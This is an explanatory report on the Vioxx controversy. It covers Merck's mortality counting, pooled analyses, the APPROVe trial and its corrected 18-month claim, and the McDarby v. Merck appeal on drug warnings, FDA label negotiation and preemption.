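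The clotting data from these trials were Merck's best evidence against the idea that Vioxx was dangerous. The relative risk of clotting events was 0.85 in September 2000 (confidence interval 0.53 to 1.35) and 1.01 in the final data (0.67 to 1.53), according to the *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*. But a larger share of the patients on Vioxx died, and the size of the difference depended on how Merck counted the deaths.

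An on-treatment count includes only deaths that occur while patients are taking the drug or soon afterwards, usually within 14 days. An intention-to-treat count keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they kept taking the drug. If a patient on Vioxx develops high blood pressure, stops the drug and has a fatal heart attack six weeks later, only the intention-to-treat count includes the death.

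On-treatment counts are useful when a drug does harm only while people take it, because including years of follow-up after they stop would dilute the difference between the groups. But these counts miss harm that persists after treatment ends, and they can undo the benefit of randomisation if side effects make frailer patients drop out of one group.

In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (2008), Psaty and Kronmal used documents from the litigation to compare what Merck calculated internally with what it sent to the FDA. Kronmal, who had been a paid expert for plaintiffs, also reanalysed Merck's data files.

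| Analysis | Deaths in study 091 (Vioxx, placebo) | Deaths in study 078 (Vioxx, placebo) | Both studies (Vioxx, placebo) | Relative risk of death (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merck's internal memo, April 2001 | 13, 3 | 21, 9 | 34, 12 | 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14, 8 | 15, 9 | 29, 17 | 1.7 (0.95 to 3.1) |
| Kronmal's analysis of the complete data | – | – | 57, 29 | 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33) |

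The relative risk in the FDA row is a simple calculation from the counts. The other two are hazard ratios, which also account for how long each patient was in the study.

In April 2001, one of Merck's statisticians found that patients assigned to Vioxx were dying at about three times the rate of those on placebo. The result was statistically significant in each study separately. Three months later, Merck sent the FDA figures that suggested a smaller excess of deaths, which could have been due to chance.

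Psaty and Kronmal attribute the change to on-treatment counting, but their figures show that this explains only part of it. In study 078, the on-treatment count removed six deaths on Vioxx and none on placebo. In study 091, Merck included the three months after the trial ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. Merck therefore shortened the counting period in one study and lengthened it in the other, and both changes favoured Vioxx. There was a case for including the extra months, because study 091 had a planned withdrawal phase, but adding them to the April figures would have given 35 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, still about twice as many.

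The FDA noticed the excess anyway. On 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the safety board and ethics boards knew of it, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing study 078. Merck replied that study 078 had no safety board, and that it had not told the ethics boards because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It described the results as "small numeric differences" that were probably due to chance, which is hard to reconcile with the April memo.

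Study 078 continued for about two more years, during which another 20 patients assigned to Vioxx died, compared with 12 on placebo. Taken alone, the difference in these later deaths could be due to chance. Psaty and Kronmal believe a safety board would have stopped the trial, partly because the patients on Vioxx were also more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease.

In its 2005 briefing, Merck acknowledged that deaths during treatment were significantly higher on Vioxx, 36 against 19, but argued that no particular cause of death stood out. It also objected to counting deaths after treatment in study 078. Merck had post-treatment data for fewer than half the patients and had followed the Vioxx group for longer. Kronmal's hazard ratio adjusts for the length of follow-up, but not for any bias in which patients Merck followed. Unlike Merck, he found a pattern in the causes of death,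 with 21 deaths from heart disease on Vioxx against 6 on placebo, and almost equal numbers from cancer. Nobody has fully explained why deaths rose so much when confirmed clotting events did not.

Merck disclosed some deaths in the 2002 label, which included interim figures of eight clot-related deaths on Vioxx and three on placebo. But Psaty and Kronmal found that Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data only in 2003, and without detailed analysis. American Medical News (2008) reported that Merck said the charges were "false, misleading" or lacked context, and maintained that it had provided complete mortality data.

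Merck's published articles on the two trials, from 2004 and 2005, gave the number of deaths but no statistical tests of them, and both described Vioxx as "generally well tolerated". Eight of the 2005 article's eleven authors were Merck employees. A second study in the same issue of *JAMA* examined who had written the Vioxx literature. Its authors accused Merck of naming prominent academics as lead authors when they had done little of the work, and of hiring outside writers without disclosing it. Ghostwriting does not change the data, but it could lead a doctor to think that an independent scientist had examined the deaths and was satisfied.

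### Combining the trials

Pooling several trials can reveal a risk that each trial is too small to detect, because more events narrow the confidence interval. But combining different outcomes can dilute a risk. If a drug doubles heart attacks from 10 to 20 but has no effect on strokes, with 30 in each group, the combined count is 50 events against 40, a relative risk of 1.25 rather than 2.

Merck's first pooled analysis, published in the journal *Circulation* in 2001, used data from September 2000 on more than 28,000 people. Merck combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes into one outcome, and compared Vioxx separately with naproxen, other NSAIDs and placebo. Vioxx looked worse only in the comparison with naproxen. The final update in 2003 covered more than 32,000 people and had the same result.

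Keeping naproxen separate was a sensible way to test the naproxen hypothesis, but it divided a limited number of events into smaller groups, which made any real difference from placebo harder to detect.

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, chose instead to look mainly at heart attacks, combine all the comparison drugs and placebo into one control group, and add each trial in the year its data became available. Their 18 trials covered arthritis and back pain. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with Vioxx was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

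The relative risk depended a good deal on the choice of outcome. In the final data, it was 2.24 for heart attacks, 1.02 for strokes and 1.55 for a combined measure that Merck had used.

The result for 2000 depended more on VIGOR than it might appear. Before VIGOR was added, the calculation included 16 heart attacks and showed no sign of added risk. VIGOR contributed 24 of the 52 heart attacks in the 2000 result. ADVANTAGE, which its critics describe as marketing, contributed another six and so strengthened the case against the drug.

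Jüni and colleagues also checked whether the excess depended on the comparison treatment. The relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other NSAIDs and 1.04 against placebo. As they found, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the check was weak because there were only 64 heart attacks in total, and the same pattern would be expected if naproxen protected against heart attacks. Their stronger argument came from 11 observational studies, which together suggested that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR result.

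Andreas Moan of Merck's Norwegian subsidiary responded in a medical journal article, *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?") (Moan, 2005). He objected that the Swiss-led team had merged data that could not properly be combined. He also cited the Swedish drug regulator, which said that the analysis omitted relevant data and that, before APPROVe, no controlled data had shown more heart attacks on Vioxx than on placebo. Jüni and colleagues had indeed omitted relevant data. They included only trials in arthritis and back pain, which excluded the large Alzheimer's trials and therefore most of the placebo evidence.

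Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues later filled that gap by pooling published and unpublished data from 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants, as HCPLive reported. They counted clotting events and deaths from any cause, so the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials considerably affected the results. By December 2000, the rate of these events on Vioxx was 2.18 times the rate on placebo, according to HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000*, but the confidence interval was wide, at 0.93 to 5.81. With more data, the estimate fell to 1.35 in June 2001, then rose slightly to 1.39 in April 2002, when the interval was 1.07 to 1.80.

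The evidence at the end of 2000 therefore justified serious suspicion, but "clear risk" is too strong for the comparison with placebo. By April 2002, when the FDA approved the new label, the placebo-controlled trials alone showed a statistically significant increase in risk, but only when their results were combined, and Merck held the unpublished data.

Merck planned a larger test that would pool the clotting events from three placebo-controlled trials in people at risk of bowel polyps or cancer, with over 25,000 participants in all. It finalised the protocol in October 2002, two and a half years after VIGOR. The safety board for the combined study never met, because results from the first of the three trials led Merck to withdraw the drug.

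### APPROVe and the withdrawal

That trial was APPROVe, which tested whether three years of Vioxx would stop bowel polyps from returning. In it, 1,287 patients took 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 took a placebo (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*).

Adjudicated clotting events occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), and there was about one additional event for every 140 people who took Vioxx for a year. Heart attacks accounted for much of the difference, with 21 on Vioxx and 9 on placebo. Ten patients died in each group. The naproxen hypothesis could not explain the result, because the trial compared Vioxx with placebo and did not include naproxen.

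*Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that Merck faxed a letter to Australian doctors on 7 September 2004 to reassure them about Vioxx's effects on the heart. APPROVe's safety board recommended stopping treatment ten days later, on 17 September, and Merck says it learned of the recommendation on the evening of the 23rd. It withdrew the drug a week after that. According to Moan, Merck could have kept selling Vioxx with the new results on the label, but chose not to because patients had alternatives.

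### The 18-month claim

When it withdrew Vioxx, Merck said that the added risk began only after 18 months of treatment. Bresalier and colleagues repeated this in their summary, writing that event rates were similar in the two groups until then. The claim mattered in the lawsuits because many plaintiffs had taken the drug for much less time. Merck argued in court that short-term use was safe, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) notes.

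The claim rested on the shape of a graph and on a statistical test of whether the ratio between the two groups' event rates stayed constant over time. Bresalier and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.01, meaning that if the ratio were constant, chance would produce a change this large only about 1% of the time. But they had said in their methods that they would measure time on a logarithmic scale, and they used ordinary time instead. On a logarithmic scale, the step from month 1 to month 2 counts as much as the step from month 18 to month 36, so early events have more influence. With the correct scale, the p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

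Merck found the error while reviewing follow-up data and said it did not affect the overall results, according to The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co corrects APPROVe trial analysis*. In June 2006 the journal removed the sentence about similar rates in the first 18 months. The journal's statistical consultant wrote that "one could not conclude from the data" that a shorter course was safe, NEJM Clinician (2006) reported.

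Even the original p-value would not have supported what Merck said in court, because a ratio that changes over time does not have to start at 1. It may, for example, start at 1.3 and rise to 3. The corrected value does not prove that the risk was constant either, since a trial with 72 events has little power to detect a change.

The 14-day rule also affected the graph, because Bresalier and colleagues had left out events that occurred more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment. When APPROVe investigators included those events, the groups seemed to diverge after four to six months, although the early difference was not statistically significant, according to HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short Term Heart Risk*. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), reported 59 events on Vioxx and 34 on placebo. The relative risk was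 1.79 and did not change substantially over time.

Other trials also suggest that the risk began earlier. In VIGOR, the two groups' cardiovascular event rates began to diverge after about a month. In *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, Kerr, Dunn and colleagues (2007) found an increased risk among patients treated for a median of only 7.4 months.

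The Alzheimer's data that Merck analysed in 2003 showed fewer clotting events on Vioxx during the first 18 months and more afterwards. Merck attributed this to chance because its pooled trials showed no such trend. A year later, it treated the same pattern in APPROVe as a real effect of the drug. Either the pattern was real and Merck had seen a warning in 2003, or it was chance and the 18-month defence had little support.

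### Estimates of harm and the vote to bring Vioxx back

David Graham, a drug safety researcher at the FDA, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He calculated this range by applying the relative risks from VIGOR and APPROVe to the number of Americans who took the drug.

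The figure is a projection that depends heavily on its assumptions. Using VIGOR's ratio attributes the whole difference between the two drugs to Vioxx, but naproxen may have prevented some heart attacks, which would make the estimate too high. Ordinary patients also take painkillers less regularly than trial participants, and they often have worse hearts, which could make the estimate too low. An earlier estimate by Graham's team, based on patient records, was about 27,000 cases between 1999 and 2003. It counted only the cases that would have been avoided if the patients had taken celecoxib instead. Each plaintiff had to prove that Vioxx caused a particular heart attack, which neither figure can show.

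In February 2005 the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 to allow Vioxx back on the market, though Merck never brought it back. They also voted 31 to 1 to keep celecoxib on the market. Ten of the 32 advisers had ties to the makers of these drugs, and *The New York Times* calculated that without those ten the vote on Vioxx would have been 14 to 8 against its return.

The advisers had a reasonable argument for leniency because Vioxx might not be unusually risky. In a polyp prevention trial of celecoxib, 16 of 685 patients on 200 mg twice a day had serious cardiovascular events, including heart failure, compared with 7 of 679 on placebo, NEJM Clinician reported. Older drugs were not necessarily safer. Patricia McGettigan and David Henry pooled 23 observational studies and found a relative risk of 1.40 for diclofenac (confidence interval 1.16 to 1.70), according to Patient Care. For Vioxx,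 the relative risk was 1.33 at 25 mg a day (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.79) and more than 2 at higher doses.

These results weaken one of the comparisons Merck had relied on since 1998. Most of the patients on "other NSAIDs" in its trials were taking ibuprofen or diclofenac. If diclofenac raises the risk of heart attacks by 40%, a trial in which Vioxx does no worse than diclofenac is not evidence that Vioxx is safe for the heart.

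## McDarby v. Merck on what doctors and the regulator were told

John McDarby took 25 mg of Vioxx a day for four years for arthritis in his hands and knee. In April 2004, aged 75, he had a heart attack and broke his hip. He sued Merck in New Jersey, the company's home state. In 2006 a jury in Atlantic City heard his case together with Thomas Cona's, who had also taken Vioxx and had a heart attack. The jurors decided the drug had contributed to McDarby's heart attack but not to Cona's. They awarded McDarby $4.5 million in compensation and $9 million in punitive damages. McDarby died in the autumn of 2007, according to 6abc's *Widow's $26M Vioxx verdict scrapped*. On 29 May 2008 three appeals judges ruled on both cases in an opinion by Judge Payne.

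The opinion begins with 52 pages of facts that deliberately favour McDarby, because Payne wrote them in the light of the verdict and left out Merck's defence. Herrmann (2008), who wrote for a blog on defending drug companies, saw the length of this account as a bad sign for Merck before he reached the legal analysis. The e-mails and sales instructions are Merck's own documents, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which ones to use in their case.

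### Two explanations for the FDA, one for the public

On 9 March 2000, Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an e-mail that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there", and that they were rare and "mechanism based as we worried it was". A mechanism-based side effect comes from the way a drug works, so Scolnick was attributing the events to Vioxx, presumably because it reduces prostacyclin.

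Eighteen days later, Merck reported the results to the FDA and issued a news release. Payne passes over a difference between the two documents. In the FDA filing, Merck put the naproxen hypothesis first, but it also wrote that Vioxx lowers prostacyclin and that the imbalance "could theoretically" make platelets slightly more likely to clump. In the news release, Merck gave doctors and patients only the naproxen explanation, which cleared Vioxx, and reported "significantly fewer thromboembolic events" among patients on naproxen.

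Merck also told the FDA that the difference between the drugs appeared in patients with and without a history of heart disease. This gave the FDA a reason to doubt that the problem was confined to the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin, the group that the VIGOR article highlighted eight months later.

Merck's chief executive, Ray Gilmartin, defended the company's conduct in the PBS interview *Merck CEO Ray Gilmartin*, saying that it issued a press release and notified the FDA as soon as it had the preliminary results. Merck did act that quickly, but the plaintiffs objected to how it explained the results. Before the announcement, Merck's scientists had looked for studies showing that naproxen protected the heart strongly enough to explain the results and had found none, although the drug had been on sale for about 20 years.

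Both sides could use Scolnick's later e-mails. On 12 April 2000 he wrote to Alise Reicin, who had helped design VIGOR, that he was "in minor agony". He wanted a trial with 10,000 patients on Vioxx and 10,000 on Tylenol, a painkiller that is not an NSAID, with safety as its main endpoint. He wrote that they would "not know for sure what is going on" until Merck ran it. On 31 January 2001 he told Gilmartin and David Anstice, who ran sales and marketing in North America, that nobody could prove naproxen accounted for all of the difference. Five days later, just before the FDA's advisory meeting, he wrote that he had been "sick at the thought we might be doing harm to patients", but added, "With all the data now available I am no longer worried."

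That last e-mail is good evidence that Scolnick was sincere, and it counts against the view that he knew the drug was dangerous and sold it anyway. It is weaker evidence that Vioxx had been shown to be safe for the heart. In September 2001 he still listed a trial of heart outcomes as the only "essential" study for the drug. Merck got as far as a letter of intent for such a trial in February 2002 but never ran it. A person can believe that a drug is probably safe while knowing that nobody has shown it, and that uncertainty can create a duty to warn.

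### What sales representatives could say

On 8 February 2001 the FDA's advisers recommended telling doctors about the excess of cardiovascular events in VIGOR. The next day Merck sent its sales force a bulletin that began, in capital letters, "do not initiate discussions" of the meeting or the trial. If a doctor asked about heart attacks, the representative was to reply that Vioxx has no effect on platelets and so cannot replace aspirin. This was accurate, but it did not answer whether Vioxx caused heart attacks.

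*The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) gives more detail. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, wrote this memo for colleagues using over 20,000 pages of Merck's internal documents. He was a critic preparing for a hearing, and he had no comparable papers from Pfizer, so he could not say whether Merck behaved worse than its rivals. According to the memo, Merck had more than 3,000 representatives promoting Vioxx and told them to say that they could not discuss VIGOR "because the study is not in the label", to offer to pass on a written question, and to show the doctor a pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card.

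Anstice gave the jury the same reason for the silence about VIGOR. Federal rules limit how drug companies promote uses that the FDA has not approved, but Waxman pointed out that they let representatives discuss safety concerns missing from the label. Merck also applied its own rule unevenly. The card summarised studies from before approval, and in 2002 the FDA refused Merck's request to add the company's analysis of those studies to the label because it was "not adequately informative".

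Merck had introduced the card in April 2000, a month after announcing the VIGOR results, but the card left those results out. One panel gave cardiovascular death rates of 0.1 on Vioxx, 0.8 on other NSAIDs and 0 on placebo, and representatives were later told to read these figures aloud. The figures rest on very few deaths, so they are not credible evidence that Vioxx was eight times safer than ibuprofen and similar drugs, or that it was infinitely more dangerous than a placebo. If they are rates per 100 patient-years, like the event rates elsewhere on the card, 0.1 represents two to four deaths.

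The range is that wide because Merck seems to have misstated how much data it had. On the card, Merck claimed 3,595 person-years of treatment with Vioxx, but in the research abstract it cited, 3,595 was the number of patients. They had taken the drug for an average of five and a half months, or about 1,650 person-years in total.

The underlying trials were also the wrong ones for judging the drug's cardiovascular safety. Fewer than 300 of their patients had taken 50 mg of Vioxx for more than six months, whereas VIGOR assigned about 4,000 people to that dose. An FDA medical reviewer told congressional staff that their relevance to cardiovascular safety was "nonexistent". Merck told representatives to show the card to doctors but not to leave it with them. In March 2001 its medical department sent one doctor the same table of deaths without the placebo column, leaving out the figure most likely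 to make him suspicious.

An August 2001 form letter misled doctors in another way. Merck wrote that the rate of cardiovascular events was 0.4% or 0.5%, depending on the reporting date. Anstice admitted at trial that this was the rate of heart attacks alone, and that the rate for all cardiovascular events, including high blood pressure, was 14.6%. The larger number is not much more helpful, because it combines mild problems with serious ones. Doctors needed the rate of serious clotting events on Vioxx in VIGOR, which was 1.1%.

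### The FDA's warning letter

On 17 September 2001, the FDA sent Merck a warning letter objecting to talks by a doctor speaking on Merck's behalf, a press release and oral statements by sales representatives. Merck had issued the press release in May after a critical article in *The New York Times*. It was titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety of Vioxx". Waxman reported that the agency called this claim "simply incomprehensible" in view of VIGOR.

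The FDA accepted the naproxen hypothesis as "a possible explanation", but objected that Merck had failed to tell doctors that it was hypothetical and that there was another reasonable explanation, that Vioxx might promote clots. Merck had given the FDA both explanations in March 2000. Four days before the letter, Anstice had left the sales force a voicemail saying, "To understand VIGOR you must understand Naproxen is cardioprotective."

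This was the second time the FDA had objected to Merck's promotion of Vioxx, but it could do little more than send a warning letter. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the agency had no power to impose civil fines for misleading advertising and rarely brought criminal cases over it.

Anstice replied that the FDA had concentrated on VIGOR and ignored the rest of the data, which showed no significant risk compared with placebo. He said Merck had dropped the speaker, and he asked to delay a corrective letter to doctors until the two sides had settled the new label. In November, Merck wrote to the doctors who had attended the talks. In the meantime, although the FDA had complained that doctors were getting an incomplete account, Merck gave its representatives stricter orders to tell them less. They were to identify VIGOR if asked, refuse to discuss its details and refer the question to head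 office. If a doctor brought up the warning letter, they were to say that it came from the FDA's advertising division and that Merck stood behind the drug's safety.

### From a Warning to a Precaution

Meanwhile, Merck was negotiating the text of the label. It had applied in June 2000 to add the VIGOR results, mainly to advertise the benefit to the stomach. It proposed describing the difference in heart attacks as "consistent with the known anti-platelet effects of naproxen". In March 2001 it proposed putting the heart results under Precautions.

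In a July 2001 planning document, Merck forecast Vioxx sales under different versions of the label. For its baseline, Merck assumed that the labels of all COX-2 drugs would describe cardiovascular effects under Precautions. Compared with that baseline, sales in 2006 might be 25% higher if the language was milder and did not mention clotting, and would be 50% lower if the information went under Warnings.

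Merck predicted in the document that a Warning would halve Vioxx sales, so it expected the heading to change what doctors did. The company therefore cannot easily argue that the difference between a Warning and a Precaution is a technicality. The document does not by itself show bad faith, because companies routinely plan for bad outcomes.

On 15 October 2001 the FDA sent its own draft, with a paragraph on cardiovascular disease under Warnings. "Be assured we will not accept this label," Scolnick wrote to Anstice that day. Anstice answered that they had known it would be ugly, and Scolnick replied that it was "ugly cubed" and called the regulators "bastards". The two sides argued for almost six months. The main points, from the accounts by Payne and Waxman, were these:

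| Issue | FDA's position | Merck's position | Label of April 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heading for the heart results | Warnings | Precautions | Precautions |
| Patients needing caution | Anyone at risk of clotting events, with examples including high blood pressure | Doctors should consider the data for patients at risk | Patients with a history of ischaemic heart disease |
| Graph of risk over time in VIGOR | Include it | Leave it out | Left out |
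| Unfinished Alzheimer's trials | Wait for the full results | Include them | Two trials included |
| Pooled studies from before approval | Leave them out | Include them | Left out |
| Naproxen as the explanation | Absent from the FDA's draft | In Merck's first proposal | Left out |

Merck won the points on the label that mattered most to its sales, and it also obtained a sentence calling the significance of the heart findings "unknown". Its representatives later quoted that sentence to doctors who brought up new studies. But the FDA kept the naproxen hypothesis off the label, which described the results as a higher risk on Vioxx rather than a lower risk on naproxen.

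The FDA gave way partly because it could not dictate the text. Sandra Kweder, the senior FDA official, told senators in 2005 that "we have to negotiate with the company" over wording and placement. She said Merck had rejected many of the agency's proposals and the agency had rejected most of Merck's. The FDA could ask a court to treat a drug as misbranded or try to withdraw its approval, but those were drastic steps for a dispute over where a paragraph should go. An opening statement at a November 2004 Senate Finance Committee hearing included the harsher charge that the FDA had "allowed itself to be manipulated by Merck".

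### One doctor and one patient

McDarby's family doctor, John Braun, first prescribed him Vioxx on 21 March 2000, twelve days after Scolnick's e-mail and six days before Merck announced the results. The Vioxx package insert contained no cardiovascular warning at the time, and Braun testified that he always read the whole insert before prescribing a drug for the first time.

Merck's representatives called on Braun at least twice a week because he prescribed a lot of painkillers. When he learned of the VIGOR results, they told him that naproxen explained the heart attacks and that Vioxx was safe for patients with heart risks as long as they kept taking aspirin. McDarby was a diabetic who took low-dose aspirin, so this advice seemed to cover him. The representatives showed Braun the Cardiovascular Card three or four times, and he understood it to mean that Vioxx was safer than a placebo. In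 May 2001 he received Merck's letter about the article in *The New York Times* and took it as confirmation that the drug was safe.

Braun also read the August 2001 paper in which the cardiologists Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol suggested that Vioxx might promote clots. He took it as a call for more research, not as advice to stop prescribing the drug. Merck then sent doctors a letter criticising the paper's data, and the letter reassured him.

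In response to the new label of April 2002, Braun stopped Vioxx for a patient who had ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. McDarby had no such diagnosis, so he stayed on the drug. In its draft from the previous October, the FDA had proposed urging caution for anyone at risk of clotting events, which fits McDarby, an elderly diabetic, much better than the final text did.

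McDarby's lawyers asked Braun whether he would have prescribed Vioxx if Merck had told him that it could increase the risk of a heart attack. "Of course not," he said. McDarby was already at risk because of his diabetes, age and sex, and Braun saw no reason to add another danger.

Doctors who give this kind of answer already know what happened to the patient. Merck could also point out that Braun kept prescribing Vioxx after reading a prominent paper that raised the possibility of clots. But Merck had sent him a rebuttal of that paper, and he had changed his practice for the one kind of patient the label singled out. His behaviour in 2002 is better evidence than his testimony, because he did not yet know about McDarby's heart attack.

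The jurors never decided this point, because the trial judge instructed them to presume that Braun would have heeded a better warning if they found Merck's inadequate. Payne thought the presumption unnecessary, since Braun had testified directly, but upheld the result because nothing in the evidence contradicted Braun's testimony. Merck objected that nobody had asked Braun about a mere "association" between Vioxx and heart attacks, which is all that a warning in 2000 could have described. Payne dismissed this as a "linguistic quibble". The objection had a little more substance than that, because Braun had explained his answer by referring to "a drug that caused clots". But the lawyers had asked him about a drug that *could* raise the risk, and a warning of an association would have told him much the same.

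### What federal law required

A federal regulation in force while Merck sold Vioxx required a drug's maker to revise the label "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of an association" between the drug and a serious hazard. The duty applied even without proof that the drug caused the hazard. When the FDA adopted the rule in 1979, it said that labels must include "both potential and verified hazards".

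This rule greatly weakened the naproxen hypothesis as a legal defence. VIGOR's results had two reasonable explanations, one being that Vioxx caused heart attacks. Merck had a duty to warn even if it did not believe that explanation or consider it the more likely one. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who testified for the plaintiffs, accepted that the trial was not definitive but still thought that a fivefold difference in heart attacks belonged in a warning.

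Merck replied that an association with Vioxx compared with naproxen is not the same as one compared with no drug, and that its placebo data at the time did not show the second kind. That argument might persuade more judges today, because for newer drugs the rule now requires reasonable evidence of a "causal association", although still not definite proof.

Merck also argued that it could not have changed the label without the FDA's permission. Another regulation lets a company add or strengthen a warning while it seeks approval, by filing a "changes being effected" supplement. The FDA can reject the change later, but the company has broken no law in the meantime. Merck wanted Lisa Rarick, a former FDA official, to testify that the agency would have rejected any attempt to add the VIGOR results this way. The trial judge excluded that opinion as speculation, and Payne agreed. Merck would have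 needed prior approval to add the whole trial, including its favorable stomach data, but it could have added a simple warning about the heart on its own and written to doctors at any time.

That also defeated Merck's preemption defence. Federal law allowed, and arguably required, the warning that McDarby said Merck should have given, so there was no conflict. McGuireWoods' *New Jersey Intermediate Appellate Court Splits Pre-emption Rulings in Vioxx Case* (2008) identifies the freedom to strengthen a label before approval as central to the court's reasoning.

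Merck's best support was the preamble to a 2006 labelling regulation, in which the FDA wrote that its approval of a label overrides conflicting state law. Payne gave this little weight because the FDA had reversed its long-standing position without inviting public comment, and because Congress had included an express preemption clause in its law on medical devices but not in its law on drugs. The FDA was mainly worried about states demanding warnings that it had considered and rejected as unscientific, but it had proposed the Vioxx warning itself.

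### Why the FDA's approval did not protect Merck

New Jersey gives drug companies a further defence that many states do not. Under its Product Liability Act of 1987, a court presumes that an FDA-approved warning is adequate unless the plaintiff produces enough evidence to rebut this. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the state's highest court wrote that compliance with FDA standards should be "virtually dispositive" unless the company deliberately concealed or failed to disclose what it later learned about a drug's harmful effects.

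Merck had a strong case under that test. It had sent the FDA the main VIGOR results within weeks and reported the three late heart attacks in October 2000. Payne did not find that Merck had concealed this information, but recognised a new way to overcome the presumption: "economically-driven manipulation of the post-market regulatory process".

The reasoning starts from the FDA's weakness once a drug is on sale. Before approval, a company needs the agency's consent and so has a strong reason to satisfy it. After approval, during the years when Merck sold Vioxx, the FDA could not order a label change or a new trial. Payne relied heavily on an article by David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, and the law professor David Vladeck, which used Vioxx as an example. If the FDA had to bargain over the label's wording, its approval was less reliable evidence that the label was adequate.

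Payne applied this to both labels. The 1999 label had been inadequate since at least 9 March 2000, when Scolnick acknowledged the events. The jury could have concluded that Merck had used its bargaining power to weaken the 2002 label for the sake of sales, while its marketing staff worked to keep the VIGOR results from doctors.

The opinion overstates the agreement among the FDA's advisers and reviewers when it refers to their "universal opinions" that a warning was appropriate. In Payne's own narrative, the advisory committee recommended including the heart data on the label, which is not the same as recommending that the data go in the Warnings section. The FDA's reviewers did support a Warning, and minutes from September 2001 record a recommendation to strengthen that section.

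### Punitive damages and the $135 claim

Merck did better on the rest of the appeal. New Jersey bars punitive damages over an FDA-approved drug unless the company knowingly withheld or misrepresented information that it had to give the agency. The trial judge had let the jury consider punitive damages because of Merck's 2000 pooled analysis of heart attacks. The FDA asked for pooled data on 28 December that year, and Merck replied eleven days later without submitting that analysis. It reported that the overall risk of clotting events was similar on Vioxx, placebo and NSAIDs other than naproxen. Payne notes that heart attacks alone were more common on Vioxx than on those other NSAIDs, and that Merck did not discuss this.

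The appeals court struck out the $9 million in punitive damages without deciding whether Merck had deceived anyone. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the US Supreme Court had held that punishing fraud against a federal agency is a federal matter. Payne thought a punitive award that depends on proving such fraud would also intrude on the FDA's job. Compensation was different because it covered McDarby's losses and rested on a manufacturer's older duty to the people who use its products.

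The distinction is logical but has an awkward result. A New Jersey jury could not punish Merck over perhaps the most serious accusation in the case, that the company had kept an analysis from the regulator, and only the federal government could act on it.

On the consumer fraud claims, the jury found that Merck had misled doctors about the risk and intentionally suppressed information. Although it did not blame Vioxx for Cona's heart attack, it awarded him the $45 he had spent on the drug. State law tripled this to $135 and entitled him to legal costs, so the judge awarded his lawyers about $2.27 million in fees. McDarby received three times the $3,968 he had spent, and his lawyers received about $1.6 million.

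The appeals court reversed all of these awards. It held that the plaintiffs were really complaining of a failure to warn, and that the Product Liability Act is meant to be the only route for such claims. Otherwise almost anyone suing over a poor warning could add a fraud claim and collect triple damages and legal fees.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey later narrowed that rule. In *Sun Chemical Corporation v. Fike Corporation* (2020), a dispute over a system for preventing industrial explosions, the court allowed a consumer fraud claim based on express misrepresentations to proceed alongside a product liability claim. According to JD Supra, the test is the nature of the claim, not the kind of damages. A future plaintiff like Cona who relied on false statements by sales representatives might therefore succeed where he failed, but one who complained only that the company failed to disclose information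 probably would not.

### Wyeth v. Levine and the criticism of the ruling

Merck appealed again, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed in October 2008 to hear the case, according to Bexis (2008), writing on the same blog as Herrmann. The US Supreme Court was then considering *Wyeth v. Levine*, another case about a drug label that the FDA had approved. Herrmann had played down Merck's loss on preemption partly because the US Supreme Court would soon settle the question. In 2009, it ruled against the industry. The justices held that a drug's maker is responsible for its label at all times and can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change. They observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers know more about their own drugs than the agency does.

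On 7 May 2009 the New Jersey court dismissed Merck's appeal in a single sentence, citing *Levine* and saying that it should not have agreed to hear the case. The dismissal left in place McDarby's compensation and Payne's new exception to the presumption of adequacy, which *Levine* had not addressed.

Industry lawyers disliked that exception. Herrmann welcomed the rulings on punitive damages and consumer fraud but complained that it was "not quite clear" what a plaintiff now had to prove. He also thought Payne had been too quick to reject a federal decision that favoured preemption. Epstein Becker Green's *NJ Appellate Division Reverses Punitive Damages Award* warns that a company could now be liable without having concealed anything, at least for drugs sold before Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007.

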